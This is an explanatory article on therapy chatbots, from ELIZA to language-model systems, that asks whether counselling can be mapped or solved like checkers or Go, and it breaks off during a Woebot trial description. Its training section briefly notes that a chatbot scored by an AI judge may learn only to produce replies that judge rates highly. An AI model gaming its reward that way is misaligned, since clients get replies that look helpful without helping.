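# Therapy chatbots: can counselling be mapped or solved like a board game?

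## What are therapy chatbots and how do they produce a reply?

A therapy chatbot is a program that holds conversations meant to relieve psychological distress or treat a disorder such as depression. The user types, or in some newer products speaks, and the program answers in ordinary language. The first program that people took for a therapist dates from 1966. Since then programmers have built such systems in three ways, which differ most in how well anyone can predict what the program will tell a client.

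Counselling and psychotherapy both treat people through conversation. Counselling usually means shorter work on a particular difficulty, such as a bereavement, and psychotherapy means longer or more structured work on a disorder, though practitioners often use "counselling" for both. Cognitive behavioural therapy, or CBT, is a structured treatment that works on thoughts and behaviour. For example, a client who expects every party to end in humiliation might write that prediction down, go to a party and compare it with what happened. In motivational interviewing, which began as a way of talking to problem drinkers, the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing instead of arguing for change. In person-centred therapy, developed by the American psychologist Carl Rogers, the therapist gives little direction and reflects the client's feelings back with warmth and acceptance. Whatever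 the method, researchers also study the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks.

### ELIZA and the quarrel over automated therapy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA in the early 1960s. The program worked purely by rearranging text, and Weizenbaum (1966) describes the procedure in *ELIZA*. The program scanned the user's sentence from left to right for keywords, some of which outranked others, and discarded all but a single phrase or sentence. Each keyword had templates. One template for "you" matched any sentence that contained "you" and ended in "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program dropped the opening words, kept "hate", and inserted it into a stock reply, "What makes you think I hate you?" It would have handled any other verb the same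 way, because nothing in the program represented what hating is.

If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed an empty remark or returned to something the user had said earlier. In the paper's sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", and the program asks whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come there. ELIZA had stored a reworded version of a line she typed near the start, and it printed that line because "Bullies" contained no keyword, although the reply seems insightful. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers found the original code in Weizenbaum's archives, ran it with the published rules and reproduced the conversation almost exactly.

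Weizenbaum modelled the best-known set of rules on a Rogerian therapist because a therapist can get away with seeming to know nothing. He pointed out that the patient supplies the understanding. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking.

Weizenbaum had seen the same thing happen with a board game. His first article, in 1962, described a simple strategy for gomoku, a game played on a grid like that of Go, and he was interested in how easily players mistook the strategy for spontaneous thought. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues from that article and an unpublished outline that he meant ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, not as a therapist. People still used it as a therapist, and according to The New Yorker's *Talking to Ourselves* (2023), his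 own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could be alone with it.

This alarmed Weizenbaum but encouraged Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had worked with him for a time and built a similar program called Doctor. *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) argued to psychiatrists for using such programs in therapy. A passage from the same journal that year, quoted in The New Yorker, describes a computer system that could handle several hundred patients an hour, with the human therapist still helping to design and run it.

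In *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, McCorduck (2020) describes the dispute between Colby and Weizenbaum, which she watched from Stanford, and admits she sided with Colby. She recalls that patients in state psychiatric hospitals might see a therapist once a month at best. Colby argued that a program they could use at any hour was better than that, whatever its drawbacks. Weizenbaum answered that people's troubles should have human listeners, and that the idea was repulsive even if Colby could make it work. Colby thought this missed the point because no human listeners were available.

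The two men were arguing about different things. Colby's claim is a comparison, which a trial could test by giving the program to some patients and nothing to others. A successful trial would not answer Weizenbaum's objection. He later widened it in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), arguing that human thought does not reduce to logical functions. *The Limits of Computation* discusses this theme in connection with ChatGPT.

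### Scripted apps

Woebot, a phone app launched in 2017 that drew on CBT, belongs to the second generation. In its early version, every message came from a bank of statements and questions that conversation designers and mental health experts had approved, according to Harvard D3's *Woebot*. Artificial intelligence was used more narrowly, to learn a user's problems, habits and turns of phrase. The company reported 1.5 million downloads by September 2023.

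Fullam (2024), in *The social life of mental health chatbots*, did fieldwork inside a company that makes a similar app. He thinks the word "chatbot" oversells these products, which he sees as interactive CBT apps with a likeable character on the front, and he cites a reviewer who compared Woebot to a choose-your-own-adventure book. When an app uses a fixed bank of messages, a clinician can read everything it could ever send and remove whatever looks dangerous. However, users whose problems the writers did not foresee get a message written for somebody else.

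### Language models

In his thesis, submitted in February 2024, Fullam wrote that nobody yet sold a therapy chatbot that composed its own replies. Little more than a year later, a laboratory at Dartmouth College had published a clinical trial of one, called Therabot. Campbell describes the trial as the first of its kind in *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* Therabot and its successors run on language models, the same technology as ChatGPT.

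A language model takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose a client has typed "I haven't slept since the funeral" and the reply so far reads "I'm so". The model might give "sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "glad" next to nothing. The software picks a token, usually by a draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. It goes on like this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. For a conversation x and a reply y made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is

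P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Many current models first write out their reasoning, which the user may not see, but they produce this token by token as well. The text x usually also includes standing instructions that the company puts before the conversation, for example to listen supportively and to give a crisis line's number if the user mentions suicide. Such instructions are the cheapest way to turn a general model into something like a counsellor.

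Shrager places language models closer to ELIZA than to the symbolic programs that came between them, because language models have no explicit representation of meaning. He also wrote in 2024 that they lose track of a conversation about as quickly as ELIZA did. This is no longer true of current models, which can follow a conversation over many pages.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At that stage, the model can continue a therapy transcript or a quarrel in a comment thread equally well. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If those examples are conversations in which clinicians wrote the therapist's lines, the model becomes more likely to produce similar replies.

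Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own replies instead of on example answers. Each reply gets a numerical score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The aim is to make the average reward as large as possible. In a board game, the reward can simply be the result, with one for a win and zero for a loss. A single reply about a funeral has no win or loss to score, so developers commonly use a reward model, which is a second model trained or prompted to score replies in place of a true measure of success. Developers often show people pairs of replies, ask which they prefer, and train the reward model to predict their choices. The chatbot then learns to produce replies that similar people would probably prefer, which may or may not be replies that help.

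Developers compare finished systems using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or conversations with a rule for scoring the answers. Scoring by clinicians is slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's replies against written criteria, such as whether the reply acknowledged the user's loss. The same judge can also supply the reward during training, in which case a chatbot that scores well may have learned little more than how to produce replies that this judge rates highly.

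This training only makes some replies more likely and others less likely. Nobody reads a reply before the client does, whereas the developer of a scripted app could at least guarantee that someone had.

### Who uses them

Woebot, Wysa and Therabot are chatbots built for mental health. People also use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for counselling.

Estimates of how many people use AI for mental health support depend heavily on how the pollster asks. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI tools in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. The figure was 28% among those aged 18 to 29, and 30% among uninsured adults compared with 14% among the insured. Only 9% of all adults had talked through a personal concern with AI as they might with a companion, which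 is the use closest to counselling. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. For younger people, KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* that put the share at 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million. Nearly two-thirds of those users had told no one about it.

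Higher figures are often shares of a smaller group. The "nearly a third" in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) is a share of adults who already use generative AI. Surveys of US adults in general also differ widely. YouGov found in August 2025 that 4% had ever used AI-powered tools for mental health or emotional wellbeing. Four months later, a poll of 507 adults for George Mason University found that 53.6% used chatbots to help manage stress, according to a summary in Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. Use was growing, but is unlikely to have grown that much in four months. "AI-powered tools for mental health" probably makes people think of a specialised app, while "chatbots to help manage stress" also covers complaining to ChatGPT for an evening.

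Britain's medicines regulator puts the share of adults who have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing at 37%. The figure appears in MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), a press release of 23 November that attributes it only to "recent research". The number and wording match Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. Censuswide surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over for the charity between 27 October and 3 November 2025. The figure was therefore a year old when the regulator repeated it, and it includes people who answered "occasionally" as well as regular users.

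In Mental Health UK's survey, 66% of those who had used a chatbot for their mental health named general-purpose chatbots, and 29% named specialised ones such as Wysa or Woebot. These groups make up roughly 24% and 11% of UK adults. The American figure for specialised tools is far lower. In West Health-Gallup's *AI tools used*, 2% of adults had ever tried a mental health chatbot or app, while 51% had used a general conversational tool, though not necessarily for mental health.

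When surveys ask about chatbots, far more people report using general-purpose ones than ones made for therapy, so most AI counselling now takes place on systems that weren't built for it. Becker's Behavioral Health's *3 in 10 adults turn to digital mental health tools* reports that, among US users of self-guided digital mental health tools, 60% used a mental health app and nearly 50% a general chatbot. But many of those apps don't hold conversations, so these figures don't show that therapy chatbots are more widely used than general ones.

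People who study board games ask whether anyone can map or solve a game, and both questions also make sense for these conversations. Mapping counselling would mean charting the courses it might take, and solving it would mean knowing the best reply at every point.

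## What makes a board game solvable?

Mapping and solving have exact meanings for a board game. The map is the game tree, which starts from the opening position. Each legal move branches to a new position, where the opponent's legal moves branch again. Branching stops at an end state, where the game is over and the rules determine the result.

Strictly, the tree connects states, and a state is everything about the game at one moment that affects what should happen next. This is usually where the pieces stand and whose turn it is. In chess it also includes whether each side may still castle, which you can't always tell from the board alone. In checkers (draughts, in Britain), earlier positions can matter too. Some draws come from repeating a position, so identical boards can have different values depending on how the players reached them. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) had to develop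 a better algorithm to keep this from introducing false draws into their proof in *Checkers Is Solved*.

### Working backwards from the end

A small version of Nim shows how a game can be solved. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With one or two counters left, the player to move takes everything and wins. With three left, that player must leave one or two, so the opponent wins. With four or five, the player to move can win by leaving three. With six, every move leaves four or five, so the player to move loses. In general, the player to move loses whenever the pile is a multiple of three. Someone facing 20 counters should therefore take two, and can know this without working through the rest of the game.

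The same reasoning works for any finite game in which two players move in turn, see everything and want opposite results. Let V(s) be the value of state s for the player whose turn it is: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. At an end state, the rules give V(s). For every other state,

V(s) = the largest value of −V(s′) over all legal moves,

where s′ is the state that a move leads to. The minus sign is there because V(s′) measures how good the new state is for the opponent. A computer that applies this rule from the end states back to the opening learns the result of perfect play. The only difficulty is the number of states.

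Researchers distinguish three degrees of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if someone has proved the result of perfect play, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. One example is Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Hex cannot end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could put a stone anywhere and then follow that same strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have the winning strategy. The proof doesn't show what that strategy is, and nobody knows it for large boards.

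A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the opening position. In gomoku, the game in Weizenbaum's 1962 article, the first player can force a win, and a program can demonstrate it. A strong solution covers every position that can arise, including those a perfect player would never reach. The pile of counters and awari, a mancala game, are both strongly solved.

### Checkers and chess

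Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, or 500 billion billion. Schaeffer's team started work in 1989 and announced a weak solution in 2007, after working forward from the starting position and backward from endgame positions.

The team worked backwards, computing the value of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten. A capture always leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose value they had already computed. The finished database records 39 trillion positions as a win, loss or draw and fits into 237 gigabytes. Computing the positions with up to eight pieces took from 1989 to 1996, and then the team stopped because the rest was too hard. When they restarted in 2001, newer computers repeated those seven years of work in a month.

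A managing program worked forwards, storing the unfinished proof as a tree and choosing positions whose values would advance it. Other programs searched onward from those positions, often until they reached ones already in the database. The rules of checkers help searches get there because a player who can capture must do so, and the board empties quickly.

The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, a tiny fraction of the total. Proving that Black cannot force a win requires only one adequate White reply to each Black move, so the search could skip the positions that follow White's other replies. The team had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

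Checkers is a draw with perfect play, as grandmasters had suspected for decades. A program with this solution can at least draw against any opponent, playing either colour. But because the solution is weak, it does not necessarily show how to win after the opponent blunders. Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, was next. Takizawa (2023) announced in *Othello is Solved* a computer proof that it is also a draw.

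Chess is far from solved. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of positions somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰, about the square of the number in checkers. A game starts with 32 pieces, and complete databases exist only for endings with up to seven, counting the kings. In February 2026 the chess site Lichess added some eight-piece endings, which it describes in Lichess' *Op1*. The new tables take up about 69 terabytes and hold 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, though these include about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. Complete eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

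### Playing well is not solving

In 1963 a checkers program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel won a single game against a capable player. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, people exaggerated this win over the years until some claimed that checkers was solved. Their own program, Chinook, was much stronger than every human player by 1996, eleven years before they proved what perfect play leads to. In chess, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but nobody has yet proved what perfect play leads to.

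A solution guarantees a result against every possible opponent, whereas a strong player only has to make fewer or smaller mistakes than the people and programs it plays. Human experts can miss the truth about a position for a long time. According to Lichess, only one move held the draw at one point in a 1984 world championship game, and analysts took about thirty years to prove it.

The value of a position is also of limited use as advice. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) points out that many drawn positions in that game are bad for one player in practice, because a single small mistake would lose. The label "draw" assumes perfect play from both sides, which people don't achieve.

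### Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaZero

A program that cannot search to the end of the game has to estimate who is winning. For decades, chess programs looked ahead as far as they could and then scored the resulting position with a formula largely written by experts. This approach worked poorly for Go. In *Eric Jang*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the AI researcher Eric Jang estimates that Go has around 361³⁰⁰ possible lines of play, based on a board of 361 points and games of up to 300 moves. He adds that no move brings an immediate reward, so a player finds out whether it was good only when the game is over.

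Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that his generation of researchers had learned to examine every move, in case a quiet one hid an attack. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, deliberately leaves moves out and worked much better in Go. It is a form of tree search, which means choosing a move by exploring possible continuations and passing their scores back to the present position. The program builds its tree by repeating four steps:

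1. Selection: starting from the present position, follow the most promising moves until you reach the edge of the tree built so far.
2. Expansion: add a new position there.
3. Simulation: estimate the value of the new position by playing on to the end of the game, often with random moves. Alternatively, as *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) notes, a trained neural network can supply the estimate.
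4. Backup: pass the value back along the path and update the average score of each move on it, switching between the two players' points of view.

After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the program plays the move it has tried most often. When its next turn comes, it searches again.

In the selection step, "promising" has to cover moves that have scored well and moves that the program has hardly tried. The version of the method that Jang describes picks the move with the highest value of

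Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average score so far, P is the probability a neural network assigns it before the search tries it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and two moves each have a P of 0.5. The first has averaged 0.6 over nine tries, and the second has scored 0.5 in a single try. The formula gives about 0.76 for the first and 1.29 for the second, so the search tries the second move next. If that move keeps doing badly, its average falls and the amount the formula adds to that average shrinks.

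AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, combined this kind of search with neural networks and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in March 2016. Plaat writes that experts had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. AlphaGo was first trained on games by human experts, while its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) describe in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

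AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of the final result. At first both are useless. The program plays a game against itself, running a tree search before every move. At the end, the rules determine the result, z, as −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (z − v)² for the positions in that game, and to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The search usually improves on the network's move probabilities, so training on those choices improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

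This process doesn't reward moves for looking sensible. In several games, AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term advantage. Training would have discouraged those sacrifices if the reward had been the number of pieces still on the board.

After 30 hours of training, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. In chess, where programs had outplayed people since the 1990s, it overtook Stockfish, then a champion program, after four hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. If chess is a draw under perfect play, as experts believe, AlphaZero made a losing mistake in each of the six games it lost, so even a program that had mastered chess had not solved it.

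### What the method relied on

AlphaZero succeeded under five conditions, which are easy to overlook because most board games meet them:

- The rules are fixed and the program has all of them, so it can work out exactly which moves are legal and what position each one leads to.
- Both players can see the whole state.
- Every game comes to an end.
- Nobody can dispute the result. Go needed some adjustment here. People finish a game by agreeing that it is over and which stones are lost, and if they disagree they play on. Go programs use a stricter set of rules, under which a computer can count the score without any judgement.
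- Practice is exact and practically unlimited. A game that the program plays against itself is a real game under the real rules. According to Scientific American, AlphaZero played around 60 million of them.

Strong play doesn't always require all five conditions. Plaat mentions that self-play also brought breakthroughs in poker and the video game StarCraft, where players cannot see everything. But those games still have an end and a clear winner, and a computer can play them over and over. Developers who want to use tree search or self-play for counselling have to find a substitute for each missing condition.

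Mathematics has an even less manageable search space than chess, because a proof can be any length and so the number of possible proofs is unlimited. AI systems can still find proofs. An early example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that adapted AlphaZero's way of learning to mathematics and solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so it could make any number of failed attempts without accepting a wrong proof. A reliable check of success can therefore matter more than a small search space, and no program can check a finished counselling session in this way.

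## Can a counselling conversation be mapped?

Mapping counselling like a game would mean listing the states a conversation can be in, the replies a counsellor can give, and the states those replies lead to. Researchers who build dialogue systems already describe conversations this way, as a Markov decision process. This is a standard description of any task in which someone makes a series of choices and chance affects the results.

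### Counselling as a decision process

Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, used this description for a chatbot that asks people to donate to a charity. The state s is the conversation so far, and the action a is the kind of move the chatbot makes next. The person's answer completes the next state, s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of ending up there. The reward R(s, a) stands for how likely the person is to donate. In counselling it would have to stand for some benefit to the client, and the value of a state would be

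V(s) = the largest value, over all possible replies a, of R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

The sum Σ averages over the client's possible answers, weighting each by how likely it is. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant benefits count slightly less.

The rule for board games needs no minus sign when applied to counselling, because client and counsellor mostly want the same thing. Unlike a chess opponent, a client can help by pointing out that the counsellor has misunderstood.

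However, cooperation makes the calculation harder. Schaeffer's team needed only the rules to solve checkers, because a solution assumes perfect play. The formula for counselling requires the probability of each answer a client might give, which can't be found in any rule book. Also, not all clients cooperate, especially if someone else made them come.

The same reply can also have different effects. "Have you talked to your family about this?" may comfort one client and anger another whose family is the problem. Some earlier dialogue planners assumed each move led to one fixed next state. Yu and colleagues instead treat the next state as a random draw from a large, unknown range of possibilities.

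Much of this apparent randomness comes from things the counsellor can't see. A transcript leaves out what the client has not mentioned, such as how much they drink or whether they mean to come back. The counsellor therefore sees only part of the state, which makes this a partially observable Markov decision process. The decision-maker works from a belief, b, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, and revises it after each answer o:

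b′(s′) is proportional to P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s).

Suppose a counsellor thinks there is a 20% chance that a client drinks heavily, and asks about it. The client answers "only socially". If 95% of light drinkers and half of heavy drinkers would give that answer, the chance of heavy drinking falls to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.76), or about 12%. The question was useful for the information it produced, even if it didn't help the client directly. Poker players reason in the same way about hidden cards, but they know which 52 cards are in the pack, while nobody has a complete list of what a client might be hiding.

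### How large would the map be?

If each party always has 1,000 distinct things to say and a session lasts 20 exchanges, or 40 messages, there are 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible conversations. The mathematician Claude Shannon published the same figure for chess in 1950. He assumed about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black, and about 40 pairs in a game.

The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary. There are far more possible messages than that, though many differ only in wording. Allowing 10,000 would give 10¹⁶⁰ conversations, still far fewer than the lines of play in Go, which Jang estimates at about 10⁷⁶⁷. Programs have mastered both games, so the number of possible conversations alone doesn't make counselling different from these games.

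A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as the same move. The rules of chess settle this, but counselling has no comparable rules, so whoever maps it has to decide whether "That sounds hard" and "You've had a lot to deal with" are one move or two.

### Scripts, manuals and codes

In a scripted app, the programmers limit what the client can say. *Waiting for a digital therapist* (Grodniewicz and Hohol, 2023) reproduces a conversation with Woebot in which the user types "I'm feeling bad" and then answers by choosing from a menu. At three of the next six turns, the menu has only one option. When users could type freely, the app sorted their words into broad categories. When one user wrote that they felt empty inside and that the faces of friends and family seemed empty too, Woebot replied that this sounded like "feeling low".

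A treatment manual maps counselling broadly, without much detail. A typical CBT manual has the therapist begin a session by checking the client's mood and going over the homework, then work on an agreed problem and set new homework. Most of the wording is left to the therapist. Sigmund Freud thought that rules for psychoanalytic treatment had limits similar to those of chess books. In his 1913 paper *On Beginning the Treatment*, he wrote that only the openings and endgames of chess can be described systematically and in full, and that players have to learn the rest by studying the games of masters. The paper deals mostly with the opening of treatment, including fees, appointments and the use of the couch.

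A century later, *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) looked for stages in 80,885 text-message conversations from a US crisis service. It used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each message comes from an unseen stage with its own typical vocabulary and estimates the stages from the words. The stages were clearest when the model used five: introductions, presenting the problem, exploring it, looking for solutions and saying goodbye. But the researchers built the model so that a conversation could only stay in its current stage or move on to the next, so it could not have detected conversations that return to an earlier stage.

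Other maps classify individual utterances. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, had 17 licensed therapists and several chatbots respond to the same two scripted clients, then coded each reply using a published list of therapeutic interventions. On average, the therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made 3 suggestions, while the chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. The chatbots also wrote more than three times as many words. They were the versions available in May 2024, so the counts may not hold for current models. The clients' messages were fixed in advance, so the study couldn't show how the suggestions would have affected the rest of the conversation.

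He and Lu (2026), in *MentalGuide*, turned such codes into a map that a chatbot can use. Working with clinical psychologists, they defined seven client states, such as asking for advice or sinking into self-criticism, and six counsellor strategies, such as asking a question or giving reassurance. Psychologists labelled real Chinese-language sessions with these codes. For each state, the resulting table gives the share of the time that counsellors chose each strategy:

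P(strategy | state) = times counsellors used the strategy in that state ÷ all strategies they used in that state.

During a conversation, a language model classifies the client's state and ranks its top three strategies, which receive 72, 64 and 36 points. Each strategy also gets points equal to its percentage from the table. The chatbot then writes a reply using the two strategies with the highest totals. A third-ranked strategy that counsellors used 40% of the time would score 76, just ahead of a first-ranked strategy that they used 3% of the time, which would score 75.

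He and Lu tested the system on 176 real conversations, counting a reply as correct only if it contained every strategy the human counsellor used at that point. The better version was correct 52% of the time. The same language model scored 39% without the table and 33% when only told to play a counsellor. The table helps a chatbot behave like these counsellors, but a reply that differs from the counsellor's isn't necessarily worse for the client.

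### What was said and how clients fared

A map needs outcomes as well as moves to show which routes are good. Ewbank and colleagues (2020) made the largest early attempt in *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning*, using about 90,000 transcripts from more than 17,000 patients in Britain who had received CBT from human therapists by instant message. People sorted what therapists wrote in nearly 300 sessions into 24 categories, and a model trained on those labels coded the rest. The outcome was whether patients improved reliably on depression and anxiety questionnaires, which they filled in before every session.

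Patients were more likely to improve if their therapists spent more of the time on CBT techniques. More talk unrelated to therapy went with less improvement and a greater chance of dropping out, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes*. A companion study, *Understanding the relationship between patient language and outcomes in internet-enabled cognitive behavioural therapy* (2020), trained a model on 340 labelled transcripts to code the patients' side of the conversation. Patients who expressed a wish or commitment to change were more likely to get better, according to the 2025 review *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*.

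Althoff and colleagues used a simpler measure of outcome. After each conversation, the service texted the client to ask whether they felt better, the same or worse, and 19% answered. They compared the 40 counsellors whose clients most often said they felt better with the 40 whose clients least often did. The successful counsellors got through the early stages faster and spent longer on solutions. When clients described their problems in nearly identical words, the successful counsellors checked their understanding in 12.6% of replies, against 4.1% for the others. The successful counsellors also used fewer stock replies, so copying the most common reply in each situation would not reproduce what they did.

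Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations*, used later data from Crisis Text Line, a US service on which volunteers counsel people by text message. They measured whether a counsellor's phrase pushes the conversation forwards or responds to what the client has already said. After "confided to anyone", clients' answers cluster around a few possible confidants, such as a sister or friend. "Sounds frustrating" can lead almost anywhere, but usually follows a description of something frustrating. The score is

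Ω = spread of the messages that come before a phrase − spread of the messages that come after it,

so a positive score means that the phrase points forwards. Across 234,433 conversations, the ones that clients rated as helpful leaned further backwards. In the longest conversations, counsellors pushed forwards less, perhaps because the talk had stalled. Only 26% of the conversations had a rating at all, and 89% of those ratings were favourable.

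*Adapting from Downturns* (2026) uses more than 1.5 million Crisis Text Line conversations to study how counsellors' skills develop over months of practice, a subject their training barely covers. Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026) study whether a language model's scores for the emotional tone of a therapy transcript can measure a client's distress.

### Why correlation does not find the best reply

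These studies compare clients who heard different things. To choose a reply, a counsellor needs to know how the same client would fare after each possible reply.

Suppose 100 clients have mild problems and 100 have severe ones. Whatever the counsellor writes, 80% of the mild group and 30% of the severe group will feel better afterwards. Counsellors send cheerful replies to 80 clients in the mild group but only 20 in the severe group. Of the 100 clients who get cheerful replies, 70 feel better (64 mild and 6 severe). Of the other 100, 40 feel better (16 mild and 24 severe). Cheerful replies appear to raise the share of clients who feel better by 30 percentage points, although they have no effect.

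Researchers can correct for severity if they have measured it, but much of what shapes both the reply and the outcome is unobserved. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) gives a simpler example. Counsellors write "you're welcome" after clients thank them, so the phrase will correlate with good outcomes, even though writing it more often wouldn't help clients.

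Crisis Text Line counsellors choose their shifts, but within a shift the service assigns clients to them at random. The researchers therefore compared counsellors only with others on the same shift. They also measured each counsellor's habits in one half of their conversations and the results in the other half, so that an easy client could not influence both. The analysis covered 4,861 counsellors with at least 80 conversations each.

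Several familiar correlations then shrank or disappeared. Positive language no longer seemed to improve counsellors' results. The link between long conversations and proper endings was close to a tautology, since a conversation that a client abandons is short. Writing longer messages and echoing the client's words were still associated with better ratings. But a model that used such habits to predict which of two counsellors would get better ratings on a shift was right only 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

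The finding about echoing also conflicts with Althoff and colleagues' finding that successful counsellors repeated less of the client's wording. The two studies used different outcomes, and Althoff's team looked only at the reply to the client's first account of the problem, so both could be right. But a developer deciding how much a chatbot should echo its users would reach opposite conclusions from the two studies.

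Even the more careful study only identifies habits of counsellors who do well. A service could use it to decide who should take more conversations, but it does not show that a particular reply would help a particular client. AlphaZero could learn the value of a move by playing it in many games and using the results. Similarly, a chatbot could choose at random among several acceptable replies and record how clients fared. Random choice would remove the confounding, but one reply in a long course of counselling probably has a small effect, so the experiment would need very many clients and a trustworthy measure of the result.

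### Techniques or common factors

Psychotherapists disagree about which parts of a conversation matter. Some think the benefit comes from specific techniques, such as testing predictions in CBT. Others think most of it comes from factors common to all reasonable therapies, such as a good relationship with the therapist and the expectation of getting better.

Supporters of common factors point to trials in which very different therapies had similar effects. Critics answer that many of those trials had methodological problems, and that two treatments can work equally well for different reasons. Almost all the evidence about what happens inside therapy is correlational. A client who is already recovering, for example, may find the therapist easier to like. To show that the relationship between client and therapist causes recovery, researchers would have to establish that it improves before the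 symptoms do, that a stronger relationship brings more benefit, and that nothing else explains both.

Both sides can cite studies that used automatic coding. Ewbank's study linked improvement to CBT techniques, though in a service that offered only CBT. *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* coded messages between clients and licensed therapists on the app Talkspace. According to Fierce Healthcare, its main finding was a link between empathetic counselling and better outcomes. In *Association of machine learning rated supportive counseling skills with psychotherapy outcome*, Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) likewise found that clients did better when therapists explored their experience and expressed understanding. The objection about mild and severe cases can be raised against all these results.

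Grodniewicz and Hohol argue that this dispute creates a difficulty for chatbots, which they call the problem of a confused therapist. By one estimate there are more than 500 approaches to psychotherapy, and their recommendations for what the therapist should do often conflict. Before training a model on therapy sessions, a developer has to choose an approach or a mixture of approaches and decide which sessions count as successful. If nobody knows which ingredients make therapy work, Grodniewicz and Hohol argue, we may be unable to build a system that delivers them.

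They concede that people who train human therapists face the same problem, which weakens the argument considerably. Human therapists help many clients even though the dispute has lasted about a century. A chatbot that imitated them well enough might reproduce the useful ingredients along with the useless ones, and a trial could show that the whole treatment worked. The argument is much stronger against anyone who wants to mark the best reply at each point on a map. If most of the benefit comes from the relationship, many different replies may be about equally good, and the best one may depend more on what has passed between the two people than on any technique.

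### A scripted Woebot against a generative one

Grodniewicz and Hohol also describe a dilemma for developers, who have to choose between the predictability of a script and the range of a language model. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest comparison of the two so far. In October 2023, Woebot's makers randomly assigned 160 American adults to two weeks with either a scripted version of the app or one in which a language model wrote some of the messages.

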